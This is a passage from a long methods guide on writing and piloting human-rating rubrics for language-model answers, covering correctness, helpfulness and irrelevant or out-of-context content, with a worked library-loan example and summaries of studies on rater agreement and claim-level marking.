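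The rubric also has to specify how many points an answer must cover. Wu and colleagues wrote a scale from 0 to 3 for a model judge, and one person applied it to 200 answers as a check. The researchers counted a score of 2 or 3 as correct, and the person and the model agreed on whether an answer was correct in 82% of cases. Most of their disagreements were between a 1 (the answer covers about half the points or fewer) and a 2 (it covers most of them). A yes-or-no item about whether an answer covers "most" of the points would therefore put the cutoff where judges disagree most. It is safer to keep the list short and require every point on it.

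Lists are the best choice for a fixed set of factual questions that a developer will reuse, because each list only has to be written once. For questions from live users, two or three narrow items are more practical. A single item that states who is asking is reasonable when raters have little time, as long as nobody relies on the mark to find out what went wrong.

### Unhelpful without an error, helpful despite one

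Correctness and helpfulness can come apart in both directions. Consider this answer to the library question:

> The library lends books for a fixed period. It may let you renew them, and it charges for late returns up to a set maximum.

The page supports all of this, so the answer passes on correctness and adds nothing out of context. It fails on helpfulness because the reader still doesn't know when to return the book or what a late return costs. Now consider another:

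> You can keep a book for 21 days. If it is late, you pay 20p a day, up to £5. The town founded the library in 1912.

The page gives 1902, so this answer fails on correctness. It is still helpful because it gives the reader the right loan period and charges, and the wrong date affects neither.

The £10 maximum in the original library answer is a harder case because the error is in something the reader asked about. One possible rule is to judge helpfulness as if every statement in the answer were true. Rehman and colleagues used a similar rule, telling raters to judge relevance separately from factual correctness and from support in the source. Under this rule, the original answer passes on helpfulness and fails only on correctness. Oddly, the rule would also count "You can keep a book for 90 days, and there is no charge if you are late" as helpful.

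The alternative is to count a required point only if the answer gets it right. The £10 answer would then fail both items, while the answer with the wrong founding date would still pass on helpfulness. This rule fits the everyday meaning of "helpful" better, and it is the right choice for anyone who plans to publish the helpfulness mark on its own.

The as-if-true rule is better for a rubric that reports all four marks together. It stops one wrong figure from lowering two marks, and whoever combines the marks can still refuse to credit a helpful but wrong answer. Raters will need practice with the rule, judging by the misplaced error in the Thai election answer.

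The rubric also needs a rule for questions that the source can't answer. In the news study, raters marked answers incorrect mainly when the article lacked the information and the model made something up instead of saying so. Raters also had trouble judging completeness in such cases. One of the raters who found a major gap in the answer to "How long did it take to end?" wrote that the article gave no specific answer, but the response could have included much more detail.

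A workable rule is to pass an answer on helpfulness if it correctly tells the reader that the source lacks the information and includes any related information the reader can use. If a reader asks whether the library accepts cards for late fees, "The page doesn't say, so ask at the desk" should pass. "I don't know" should fail, because the reader can't tell whether the page lacks the information or the model failed to find it. Fawzi and colleagues judge actionability similarly, accepting general advice when the model couldn't find enough information, as long as the advice is clear and not made up.

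### How much irrelevant content counts

A "yes" on the irrelevant content item means the model's answer has a fault, so raters need a test for whether a sentence is irrelevant and a threshold for how much irrelevant material justifies a "yes".

To test whether a sentence is irrelevant, a rater can imagine deleting it. The sentence is irrelevant if the stated asker would lose nothing they need to understand, trust or act on the answer. Definitions of difficult terms and warnings about exceptions pass this test. Repeated facts fail it, so repetition counts as irrelevant unless the rubric exempts it. It makes sense to exempt greetings and short linking phrases, because otherwise nearly every answer would be marked as containing irrelevant content.

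Evaluators have set very different thresholds. The table applies four of them to the library answer, assuming that claims 5 and 6 are irrelevant and ignoring the error in claim 4.

| Rule | Effect of irrelevant material | Result for the library answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | None, if the answer also addresses the question | Relevant |
| Wu and colleagues | One or two background sentences cost nothing, but more can lower a score from 0 to 3 | Probably no deduction |
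| Rehman and colleagues | A "substantial" amount lowers the mark from 1 to 0.5 | 1 or 0.5, depending on whether two claims out of six are substantial |
| *RAG-QA Arena* | An ideal answer has none, but raters only compare two answers | No mark of its own |

The rule used by Fawzi and colleagues is a helpfulness item, though they call it something else. It penalizes answers that don't address the question, but a model could double the length of every answer with padding and keep a perfect score.

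Wu and colleagues' judge lowers the score if the irrelevant content contains factual errors, or if it is nearly as long as the useful content or longer. This leaves it unclear how to treat an answer that has more than the two irrelevant sentences that go unpenalised but is less than about half padding. A scale from 0 to 3 can allow for some of this uncertainty, but a yes-or-no item needs one definite cutoff.

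The middle mark used by Rehman and colleagues covers answers with substantial irrelevant material, but also answers that are indirect, address only part of the question or omit something important. A developer who sees 0.5 therefore can't tell whether to make the answers shorter or longer. The study offers little evidence on how well raters can use the mark, because both raters gave the top mark to all 60 answers in two of the three experiments. In the third, they disagreed on one answer out of 30.

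Under the strictest threshold, one irrelevant sentence is enough to mark an answer as containing irrelevant content. *RAG-QA Arena* used a similar rule to check its human-written reference answers, rejecting those with clearly irrelevant information. The rule is easy to apply, but it penalises length. Suppose each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being irrelevant. An answer of four sentences then has a 19% chance of being marked, and an answer of 20 sentences has a 64% chance, even though the expected proportion of irrelevant sentences is the same in both.

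A looser threshold, such as "enough to get in the reader's way", is closer to what people mind about padding. But raters must then judge severity, which the raters in the news study did inconsistently. A fixed minimum of two irrelevant sentences avoids that judgement but can make the mark depend on a borderline case. In the library answer, claim 6 settles the mark if one irrelevant sentence is enough, but if the minimum is two, the mark depends on claim 5, which is debatable.

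For answers of a few paragraphs, the best starting point is to mark an answer as containing irrelevant content if even one sentence fails the deletion test, unless a written exemption covers that sentence. If nearly every answer gets the mark, it doesn't separate good systems from bad ones, and the threshold should go up.

### Irrelevant content and out-of-context content

Whether a sentence is irrelevant depends on the question, and whether it is out of context depends on the source, so it can have either fault without the other. The statements below about the letterbox and the café are invented additions to the library example.

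| | Helps the borrower | Does not help the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports it | You pay 20p for each late day | The town founded the library in 1902 |
| The page is silent | You can return books through the letterbox at night | The library has a café |

If the reader had asked "How old is the library?", claim 6, the founding date, would be the most relevant sentence in the answer, but its support in the source would not change.

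Claim 5, about other libraries dropping fines, is out of context whoever asks, but its relevance depends on the asker. Under the stated purpose it is also irrelevant, because a member with a late book still owes 20p a day whatever other libraries do. It would be relevant, though still out of context, for somebody deciding which library to join. If the library added a line about fines elsewhere to its page, the claim could become supported, but it would be no more useful to the borrower.

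Marking claim 5 under both items records two separate faults, because the claim goes beyond the source and also fails to help the reader. A double mark for the £10 error would count one fault twice. The two faults in claim 5 also need different fixes. An instruction to use only the page would remove claim 5 but leave claim 6, while an instruction to include only what the borrower needs would remove both claims but keep the mention of the letterbox.

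## Wording the items and testing them in a pilot

Raters grading a long answer won't reread several pages of definitions before each mark. Most of the time they work from the item itself, so a careful definition helps little if the item is vague.

### From a vague quality to an item

A team might start with the item "The answer is accurate and stays reasonably close to the source." Five steps turn this into an item that different raters can apply the same way.

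1. Name one fault or merit. An answer can be accurate but go well beyond the source, and a rater who thinks so has no right mark to give. The team splits the statement in two and continues with "The answer stays reasonably close to the source."
2. Remove words of degree. "Reasonably" lets each rater choose a standard, and so do "mostly", "sufficient" and "significant". The team is worried about outside material, so the item becomes "The answer contains factual statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts."
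3. State the threshold. The plural "statements" leaves it unclear whether one is enough. "At least one factual statement" settles this.
4. Specify the evidence. A rater who agrees with this item has to copy out a statement that could be true alongside the source but that "According to the source" doesn't fit.
5. Add a clear yes, a clear no and a borderline case with a ruling.

The borderline case is the most useful of the three examples, because most raters would get the clear ones right anyway. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had people mark short answers to trivia questions, with instructions that consist mostly of rulings on borderline answers. "December" fails if the right answer is "December 20", while "December 20, in Paris" passes as long as the extra detail isn't wrong. On a sample of 1,200 answers, the three raters agreed with the majority verdict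 98.5% of the time on average. But they might have done nearly as well without the rulings, because trivia answers are so easy to mark.

Items can be even more specific. In *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write questions for judging sets of retrieved documents. Each question had to name particular facts, entities or numbers, and could not use phrases such as "relevant content". An item that raters reuse for every answer can't name such facts. A team can get much of the benefit by keeping the item general and adding a line for each question the model answers, such as the points that a helpful answer has to cover.

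### Four poor items, rewritten

The rewritten items below are for the library question. The helpfulness item names the asker and the required points, so it would need different details for each question.

| Quality | Poor item | Problem | Rewritten item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The answer is mostly accurate | "Accurate" could mean true to the page or true in the world, and "mostly" excuses the £10 | No statement in the answer contradicts the source |
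| Helpfulness | The answer is helpful and well written | It covers two merits and names no asker | If everything in the answer were true, a member with a book at home would learn the loan period, the daily late charge and the maximum charge |
| Irrelevant content | The answer contains too much irrelevant content | Raters differ on how much is too much | The answer contains at least one sentence that this member could lose without understanding, trusting or using the answer any less |
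| Out-of-context content | The answer includes information not found in the context | The £10 is not on the page either, so raters may count a contradiction here | The answer contains at least one factual statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts |

Each item then needs examples. Every example in this table is either a whole short answer or the one sentence that decides the mark.

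| Quality | Clear agree | Clear disagree | Borderline case and ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | "Loans last three weeks." | "The most you can pay is £10." | "You can renew once." Agree: leaving out the exception for reserved books is an omission |
| Helpfulness | "You have 21 days, then pay 20p a day up to £5." | "The library lends books for a fixed period and charges for late returns." | "You have 21 days, then pay 20p a day up to £10." Agree: the correctness item records the error |
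| Irrelevant content | "The town founded the library in 1902." | "You pay 20p for each late day." | "So remember, you have 21 days," after the answer has already given the loan period. Agree: repetition counts |
| Out-of-context content | "Many British libraries have dropped fines." | "Loans last three weeks." | "A late book reaches the maximum charge after 25 days." Disagree: the rater can work this out from the page |

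### The tendency to agree

These items are all statements for raters to agree or disagree with, and survey researchers have distrusted that form for decades. Some people tend to agree with almost any statement. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) report in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that more than a hundred studies have found this tendency, called acquiescence. They list three explanations: some people are agreeable by temperament, some defer to the apparent expertise of whoever wrote the statement, and some are saving effort.

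The third explanation seems the most relevant to paid grading. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a theory that people automatically accept a statement as they take it in. Rejecting it requires a second, more effortful look, which people with little ability or motivation may skip. A rater who has already graded many long answers that day could easily skip it too.

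The agree/disagree form also adds a step. Someone who reads "I am generally a happy person" has to work out how happy they are and then translate that into agreement or disagreement. This second step can go wrong, since a person could disagree because they are unhappy or because they are always happy and find "generally" too weak. A question that asks about the quality directly, such as "How often are you happy?", avoids this step. Survey researchers call this an item-specific question.

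Saris and colleagues compared the two forms in four experiments within the European Social Survey, each covering 10 to 23 countries. People answered questions on the same topic in both forms, about an hour apart. The researchers used the correlations between answers to estimate each question's quality, defined as reliability multiplied by validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error. Validity is the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's opinions and not from how they habitually use that type of scale.

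One question was about admitting immigrants of the same ethnic group as most of the country. With a five-point agree/disagree scale, its reliability was 0.74 and its validity 0.65, for a quality of 0.48. With four item-specific options, from "allow many" to "allow none", its reliability was 0.85 and its validity 1, for a quality of 0.85. The item-specific form also did better on nearly every other question. The main exception was a question about whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients, which people answered badly in every form, probably because they didn't know the answer.

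Earlier, smaller comparisons gave mixed results, but Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions*, also recommend item-specific questions for most purposes. Both research groups studied people reporting their own views or circumstances. A rater can check a statement against a text and has only two options. If the item sets a threshold of "at least one", the rater can easily convert a judgment into an answer, so the two forms probably differ less in grading than in these surveys.

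Acquiescence, the tendency to agree, can still affect yes-or-no answers. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* re-examines experiments in which researchers randomly gave people one of two opposite versions of yes-or-no questions. Acquiescence had inflated estimates of how many people believe conspiracy theories.

Agreeing with a statement without checking it distorts the results most when the statement reports a rare fault. If a statement is true of a share *p* of answers, and a rater agrees without checking a share *a* of the time and is otherwise correct, the rater will agree for *p* + *a*(1 − *p*) of the answers. Suppose *a* is 10%, contradictions occur in 20% of answers, and out-of-context statements occur in 10%. The rater will agree that 82% of answers are free of contradictions, when the true figure is 80%, but will report out-of-context statements in 19% of answers, nearly twice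 the true rate.

### When agreeing is sometimes good and sometimes bad

Agreement indicates a strength on two of the items and a fault on the other two, so raters can easily make mistakes. A rater who thinks an answer is good may tick "agree" on all four and record two faults by mistake, which nobody can later tell apart from real judgements.

Survey designers often mix polarity on purpose. If half the statements on a topic are worded in each direction, someone who agrees with all of them gets a total near the middle. Saris and colleagues object that there is no reason to believe such a person belongs there. The reversed statements also had lower quality, at about 0.2 for two statements about what doctors "rarely" do, compared with about 0.4 for the versions with "usually". Balancing only helps when scores from several statements about the same thing are added together. The four items measure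 different properties, so an error on one cannot cancel an error on another.

Rewording all four items so that "agree" is always the favorable rating isn't much better. To report padding, a rater would have to disagree with "The answer contains no irrelevant content", and people make more mistakes when disagreeing with a negative statement. The correctness item already has this problem.

It seems better to drop "agree" and "disagree" and name the two possible findings. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a review of survey research, gives a two-option example from a health question, where the choices are "good" and "bad" instead of "agree" and "disagree". For the rubric, the choices could be:

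- Correctness: "contradiction" or "no contradiction".
- Helpfulness: "all required points" or "a point is missing".
- Irrelevant content: "irrelevant sentence" or "none".
- Out-of-context content: "out-of-context statement" or "none".

The items and thresholds stay the same, but the rater no longer has to remember whether a yes on each item counts for or against the answer. This is an inference from survey research, since none of these studies tested the change on raters who grade texts.

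Raters should also copy out the sentence that led them to report each fault. This makes them less likely to report faults by reflex, but it also makes "none" the quickest choice, so tired raters will be more likely to miss faults than to report false ones. Mixing in a few answers with known faults can show how often raters miss them. A team that has to keep "agree" and "disagree" to match earlier results can print the meaning beside each button, for example "Agree (fault present)".

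### "Cannot tell" and "does not apply"

If raters have no way to express doubt, they guess, and their guesses can't be distinguished from their other marks. Political polls have the same problem. According to *Measurement Gap*, fewer than 9% of 180 media polls analyzed offered an explicit "don't know" or "not sure" option, and leaving it out makes the public look better informed than it is.

But a "cannot tell" option also lets raters easily avoid difficult answers. If they use it for the hardest tenth, agreement will be high on the remaining, easier set. Thakur and colleagues found a good compromise by letting raters mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" when they had trouble judging it, for example because they lacked the knowledge. Someone would then review the answer. Raters still had to lean one way, so no answer dropped out of the results.

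The rubric should restrict such marks to specific obstacles, such as a missing page or a technical term that the rater doesn't know. Raters shouldn't use them when they doubt how a rule applies. If they are unsure whether a sentence contradicts the source, they should follow the earlier rule and treat it as out of context. If they are unsure what "irrelevant" means, the item's wording needs more work.

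A "does not apply" option matters most for refusals. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers are "I don't know" and 12 of the other 60 contradict the source. If refusals pass the correctness item, as they do under the definition used here, 88% of answers are free of contradictions. If refusals are excluded, the figure is 80%. Adding "does not apply" to every item would let raters use it inconsistently. Asking "Does the answer make any factual statement?" once, before the four items, is simpler and lets the team report both figures.

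### Running the pilot

Other people will interpret some items in ways the team didn't foresee, however carefully the team words them. A pilot lets the team find these interpretations before they affect hundreds of marks.

The raters first mark the same small set of answers, each working alone. If they talk while marking, they may agree because of a discussion that the next group of raters won't have heard. As a rule of thumb, twenty to thirty answers is a practical size. The team should add answers with known faults and some that look borderline to a random sample, because a random sample can miss a fault. If a fault occurs in 10% of answers, a random set of 20 has a 12% chance of containing no example of it.

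The raters then compare their marks and the sentences they copied out. They should compare the sentences even when their marks agree, because raters can give the same mark while applying different rules, as with the out-of-context mark on the library answer.

Disagreements have different causes, and only some require a new rule. If a rater overlooked the £10, they will change the mark once somebody points it out, and the item can stay as it is. If two raters both saw the sentence about 1902 but disagree over whether one sentence is enough, the threshold needs to be clearer. If they disagree about whether a borrower needs to know about renewal, they have different views of what the asker wants. More discussion may not settle that, so whoever owns the evaluation should decide and write the decision into the rubric.

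After revising the rules, the raters mark new answers, because marking the old ones again would mostly test whether they remember the discussion. The team can stop when most of the remaining disagreements are oversights. If raters still disagree on an item after two or three rounds, the team should split it or drop it.

### Three private rules for "context"

*COBIAS* (Govil, Jain and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when raters start the main task with different readings of an item. The researchers studied sentences that express stereotypes. They had a language model insert blanks where someone could add background information, then asked three people whether each of 3,614 sentences with blanks "makes sense", yes or no. The blanks had to "add informational context". The instructions gave a good example and a bad one but no general rule for telling them apart.

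Fleiss' kappa was -0.08, so the raters agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. One of them had answered yes to 95.8% of the sentences. Interviews revealed that each rater had been applying a different rule, which the researchers illustrated with the sentence "The bartender is an alcoholic":

- The first rater accepted additions that reflected real situations, such as "underpaid".
- The second accepted anything that left the wording correct, such as "Irish" or "arrogant".
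- The third required the longer sentence to follow strictly from the original.

The interviews suggest that agreement was low simply because the item didn't specify which of three workable rules raters should use. Govil and colleagues instead took the low agreement as a sign that context is highly subjective. The raters could ask questions before and during the task, but that didn't expose the differences between their rules, because people rarely ask about a word they think they understand. Comparing marks on the first 20 sentences would probably have shown that one rater was saying yes to nearly everything.

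Two more raters, both from human-computer interaction, then marked a sample and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. The researchers attribute this agreement to the raters' shared background in computer science. If so, the pair agreed because they brought similar assumptions to the task. The wording was as vague as before, and raters from another field could disagree again.

The final dataset kept the 2,291 sentences that at least two of the original three raters had accepted. Majority voting did not fix the flaw in the item, because one rater accepted almost everything, so most sentences needed only one more vote.

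The word "context" is also risky in this rubric because a rater could take it to mean the source, the question or general background. "Out-of-context content" is convenient as a team's internal name, but the item that raters see should refer to "the source".

### Revising a checklist from disagreements

Disagreements can also guide the revision of a whole checklist, as van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) found in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*. The checklist they studied has 21 yes-or-no items on how fully a paper reports a statistical analysis that groups people by how they change over time. Five language models marked 38 papers on post-traumatic stress that experts had already marked, and the team examined the items on which the models' answers differed from the experts' or from one another's.

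Many of these items were unclear about how much was enough. One was about whether a paper gave the size of each group for every statistical analysis it had tried. The language models often answered yes after finding the sizes for some analyses, while the experts answered no unless the paper gave them for all. The revised checklist has one item for the final analysis and another for all the analyses tried. Another unclear item, about "information" on how the variables were distributed, now lists the kinds of test that count. The team also removed conditions from items. For example, "If classification of cases in a trajectory is the goal, is entropy reported?" became "Is entropy reported?" because it was unclear how to mark a paper with another goal. Eight experts commented on the changes.

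On the post-traumatic stress papers, Fleiss' kappa among the five models and the human marks rose from 0.41 to 0.60. Each model's agreement with the human marks also rose, from a range of 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73.

Better wording probably explains only part of this gain. The team also dropped four troublesome items, which could raise average agreement even if the others had stayed the same. The researchers matched the experts' old marks to the new items rather than having the papers marked again with the new checklist, and they suspect that this distorted the results for some items. Kappa was also about 0.60 on papers from two other fields, but nobody tried the old checklist on those. Most of the raters were models, so the study doesn't show how much agreement between people would improve.

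Higher agreement on items didn't always lead to higher agreement on totals. GPT-5 mini's agreement with the human marks rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but the correlation between its ranking of the papers and the human ranking fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The other four models' rankings moved closer to the human one.

The method is still a quick first step. A team can run several models over draft items in an afternoon and look for words that the models interpret differently from the writer. But a model can misread an item that people find clear, and several models can share a misreading, so the items still need a pilot with human raters. Problems can also easily remain after revision. One item in the revised checklist still covers both whether the researchers considered alternative analyses and whether they documented them clearly.

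### When to freeze the rubric

A rubric that does well in a pilot may no longer match what its users want after they have graded a few hundred answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied nine practitioners who graded model outputs with a tool that helped them set criteria. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written all the criteria in advance.

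The people who write the rubric have good reason to first grade real answers from every system they plan to compare. A team that has only seen short answers won't think to write a rule about repetition. Letting raters adjust the rules as they go can also bias the comparison. Suppose raters mark system A's answers in the first week and system B's in the second, and in between decide that repetition no longer counts as irrelevant. System B will appear to have less padding even if the two systems write identically.

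The team should freeze the items, definitions and rulings before the main round of marking, and give the rubric a version number. Raters will still meet cases that no rule covers. They can apply the nearest rule, record the case in a shared log and leave any rule change for the next version. The team should also mix answers from different systems in the marking order, so that any drift in the raters' standards affects every system about equally.

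If raters discover halfway through that an item has two readings, the team should fix it right away, because nobody could interpret further marks on the old wording. Raters should then mark the earlier answers again on that item. The team often can't convert the old marks to fit the new wording, even though that would save work. For example, an old "yes" to "The answer contains too much irrelevant content" shows that the rater found some, but an old "no" could mean one irrelevant sentence or none, and a rater would have to reread the answer to find out which.

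## Judging the whole answer or its separate claims

An answer fails the correctness item if it contains a single contradiction, whether it makes 5 claims or 40. Clear wording and a good pilot don't change this. A model that writes longer answers will fail more often, even if its individual claims are just as accurate.

### How length affects a single mark

If each claim in an answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* claims are right is *p*ⁿ.

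| Chance that each claim is right | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |

For a 40-claim answer to be wholly right 90% of the time, the model would have to get 99.7% of its claims right.

Length can also reverse a comparison between two systems. If one system writes 40 claims per answer and gets 98% of them right, 45% of its answers pass. If another writes 10 claims per answer and gets 96% right, 66% of its answers pass, although its claims are wrong twice as often. The out-of-context item has the same problem, and so does the irrelevant content item, as the earlier calculation for sentences showed.

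Errors within a real answer are close to independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies and used a program to check each fact against Wikipedia and web searches. The correlation between an error in one fact and an error in the next was about 0.1, and it was near zero for facts further apart. Including the 0.1 correlation in the calculation raises the 45% only to about 48%. Differences between questions probably matter too, since errors concentrate in answers to hard questions, leaving more of the other answers free of errors.

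Longer answers also had a lower share of correct facts. When Zhao and colleagues asked for 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were supported, compared with 90.5% when they asked for 500. They think the model runs out of facts it can produce reliably. A model that answers from a supplied source can draw its facts from that source, so its accuracy may fall less as answers get longer.

In one of their experiments, the biographies contained about 60 facts after the opening sentence, and about 91% were supported. At that rate, the formula predicts that fewer than one answer in a hundred would be free of errors. Nearly every answer would then fail a yes-or-no judgment of the whole, so that judgment couldn't separate a good system from a bad one.

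Failing a whole answer for any error is still right for some uses. A nurse who reads an answer about doses needs to know whether anything in it is wrong, and a longer answer gives her more chances to encounter an error. For other uses, evaluators can tolerate minor errors, mark each sentence or claim separately, or check the answer against a list of required points.

To compare these methods on the library answer, it helps to write its six claims as four sentences:

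> You can keep a book for 21 days and renew it online once, unless another reader has reserved it. If you are late, you pay 20p a day, up to £10. Many British libraries have dropped fines. The town founded the library in 1902.

### Tolerating harmless errors

The simplest change is to keep one mark for the whole answer but ignore errors that wouldn't mislead the asker. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between language models, includes a prompt that rubric writers could adapt. A model judge reads some facts from a news article and decides whether they are "likely to lead a reader to a significantly incorrect understanding of the event", answering true or false with a short reason.

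Human raters would probably disagree about "significantly", just as the raters in the news study disagreed about which gaps were major. Naming the harm is safer. For the library, the item could be "The answer contains a contradiction that would lead a member to return a book late or expect the wrong charge." The £10 maximum meets this description, but a wrong founding date doesn't.

Raters can answer this item only after they have reported a contradiction. The team keeps the strict mark and also learns how many of the failures matter.

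The tolerant mark depends less on length, as long as the extra claims don't affect what the asker does. If only 10 of the 40 claims could mislead the asker, and each is right 98% of the time, 82% of answers pass, compared with 45% when all 40 claims must be right. But the mark doesn't show whether a failed answer has one harmful error or six, and someone has to decide for each question what counts as harm.

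### The LONGEVAL experiment

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) reports the main human experiment on smaller units. People judged whether source texts supported their summaries, and any statement that contradicted the source or added to it counted as an error.

The team first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 included human evaluation of long summaries. Of those, 37 had raters judge the whole summary at once, and 12 reported how well the raters agreed.

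The team then compared two ways of judging 120 summaries, which averaged a little over 200 words. Some summarized science fiction stories, and the rest summarized biomedical articles from PubMed. People wrote some of the summaries, and language models wrote the others.

In one method, three raters each scored the whole summary, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. In the other, the team split the summary's sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. Three raters then marked yes or no for whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of yes marks.

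The team converted all scores to a 100-point scale, calculated the standard deviation of the three raters' scores for each summary, and averaged the results.

| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Yes-or-no marks per clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed articles, with the models kept from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

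Raters' scores were closer together in every setting when they marked individual clauses, though the improvement was smallest where the models couldn't copy. Both methods ranked the systems the same way, so marking clauses mainly made the estimates more precise.

The experiment changed the unit, the scale and the raters at the same time, so this is not clear evidence for yes-or-no marking. For the stories, the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study, and for the articles the team hired new people in case marking clauses had influenced the first group. Nobody gave a whole summary a yes-or-no mark, as a four-item rubric requires.

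Averaging alone could explain much of the gain. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and a rater has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each one. The rater's score would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, close to what the team found, compared with 30 points for a single yes-or-no mark with the same chance of error.

The marks on single clauses were less consistent than the averages. All three raters agreed on 82% of the clauses in the story summaries and 74% in the PubMed summaries, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.74 and 0.53. A developer who wants to know which clauses are wrong, not just how many, has to rely on the marks for single clauses.

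### Changing only the unit

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the clinical study that appeared earlier under its first title, *LongQAEval*, came closer to isolating the effect of the unit being judged. Doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 each answered 100 real patient questions, and three physicians judged each of the 300 answers. The same physicians rated both the whole answer and six sentences chosen at random from it, using the same five-point scale of agreement.

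The researchers merged the five levels into three and used Randolph's kappa, which also corrects for chance, to measure agreement. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for sentences, but agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32.

They also combined the sentence ratings into one yes-or-no correctness mark per answer, which an answer failed if any sampled sentence was wrong. Agreement on that mark was 0.88. This is encouraging for a strict correctness mark built from smaller judgements, but agreement was easier to reach because the physicians found almost no wrong sentences.

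The fall in relevance is probably due to its definition, which required an answer to address "all the concerns included in the question". A single sentence can rarely do that, so raters had to guess how much each sentence should address. One physician called sentence marking "kind of tricky" because the sentence still had to make sense in context. The helpfulness item would have the same problem, since it also depends on the whole answer. The irrelevant content item is easier to apply to one sentence, as long as the rater has read the others, because in the deletion test the rater only judges what the asker would lose without that sentence.

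When physicians judged whole answers in this study, the shortest ones scored lowest for correctness, although the formula predicts lower scores for longer answers. The doctors' answers averaged 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.92 and 0.93 for the models' longer answers. Judged by sentence, the doctors' answers scored 0.99. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook detail for accuracy. The formula assumes that raters find every error and consider nothing else, but people who read several paragraphs and give one mark may miss errors and let other qualities affect the mark.

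A rater who judges sentences separately may miss an error that depends on context, such as a dose that is wrong because of what another sentence says about the patient. The physicians may also have been less consistent when marking sentences. When they judged six answers a second time, they repeated their earlier verdict on correctness 86% of the time for sentences and 97% for whole answers, but six answers are too few to confirm the difference.

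### Marking a sample of the units

Raters can save time by marking only some of the clauses or sentences. Krishna and colleagues tested this by drawing random subsets of the clause marks they already had. Half the clauses ranked the summaries in an order close to the one from all the clauses (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order). Some of that similarity is guaranteed because the full set includes the half it was compared with.

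The spread between raters' scores rose by 30% to 40%. When raters judged 30% or fewer of the clauses, the PubMed scores varied more between raters than the whole-summary ratings had. Giving each rater a different random sample worked better than giving them all the same one, probably because the different samples together covered more of the text.

In the clinical study, rating three sentences per answer took about as long as rating the whole answer once, and the resulting scores had a rank correlation above 0.8 with scores from all six sentences.

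Sampling claims works well for estimating an average across many answers but poorly for the strict mark. If one of an answer's 40 claims is wrong, a rater who checks a random half has a 50% chance of missing it. If three are wrong, the chance of missing all three is still 12%. A team that samples should therefore report the share of supported claims and not say that any one answer is free of errors.

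Another way to save time is to highlight the source passages that seem to match the clause. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses from story summaries, left 50 unchanged, and had raters look for the errors with and without highlights. Accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with them, whether a program or the researchers chose the highlights.

Highlights sped up rating for the first five clauses of a summary, from a median of 116 seconds per clause to 85 when the program chose the highlights and 60 when the researchers chose them. After that, raters knew the story and gained little. Four of the five raters questioned said the highlights helped only sometimes, mostly when a summary was nearly copied from the source. An unsupported claim has no matching passage to highlight, so the rater has to search the whole source anyway. The researchers advise raters to read the whole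 source first.

### What splitting an answer into claims costs

Sentences and clauses are easy to separate, but one sentence can contain several claims. The second sentence of the library answer gets the daily charge right but the maximum wrong, and a single mark can't show both. Splitting the answer into claims fixes this but creates other problems.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove context that a rater needs. For example, a rater can't check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film. This problem was uncommon in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), in which two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had split from 15 answers. Thirteen claims needed surrounding text to make sense, and one misreported the answer.

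Errors in how claims connect are harder to notice when raters judge each claim separately. Suppose an answer reads "You can renew a book online once. That costs 20p a day." This is wrong because the library charges 20p a day for lateness, not renewal. But if a rater splits the answer into "You can renew a book online once" and "The library charges 20p a day", both claims pass. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a test set of such cases, in which every claim agrees with the source but the combination misleads. Raters should mark each claim inside the full answer, and the rubric should let them report errors that only the combination creates.

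If the score is the share of supported claims, every claim has equal weight, so the founding date counts as much as the late charge. Padding an answer with supported claims also raises its score. The library answer has four supported claims out of six, or 67%. If it repeated those four in other words, it would have eight out of ten, or 80%.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retested five training methods meant to make models more accurate. They used VeriScore, a program that has a language model extract claims and check them against web search results. They found that VeriScore gave credit for bare song titles and credited "was a community leader" twice in one biography. A model that had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez got credit for remarks such as "Garden designers design and plan gardens."

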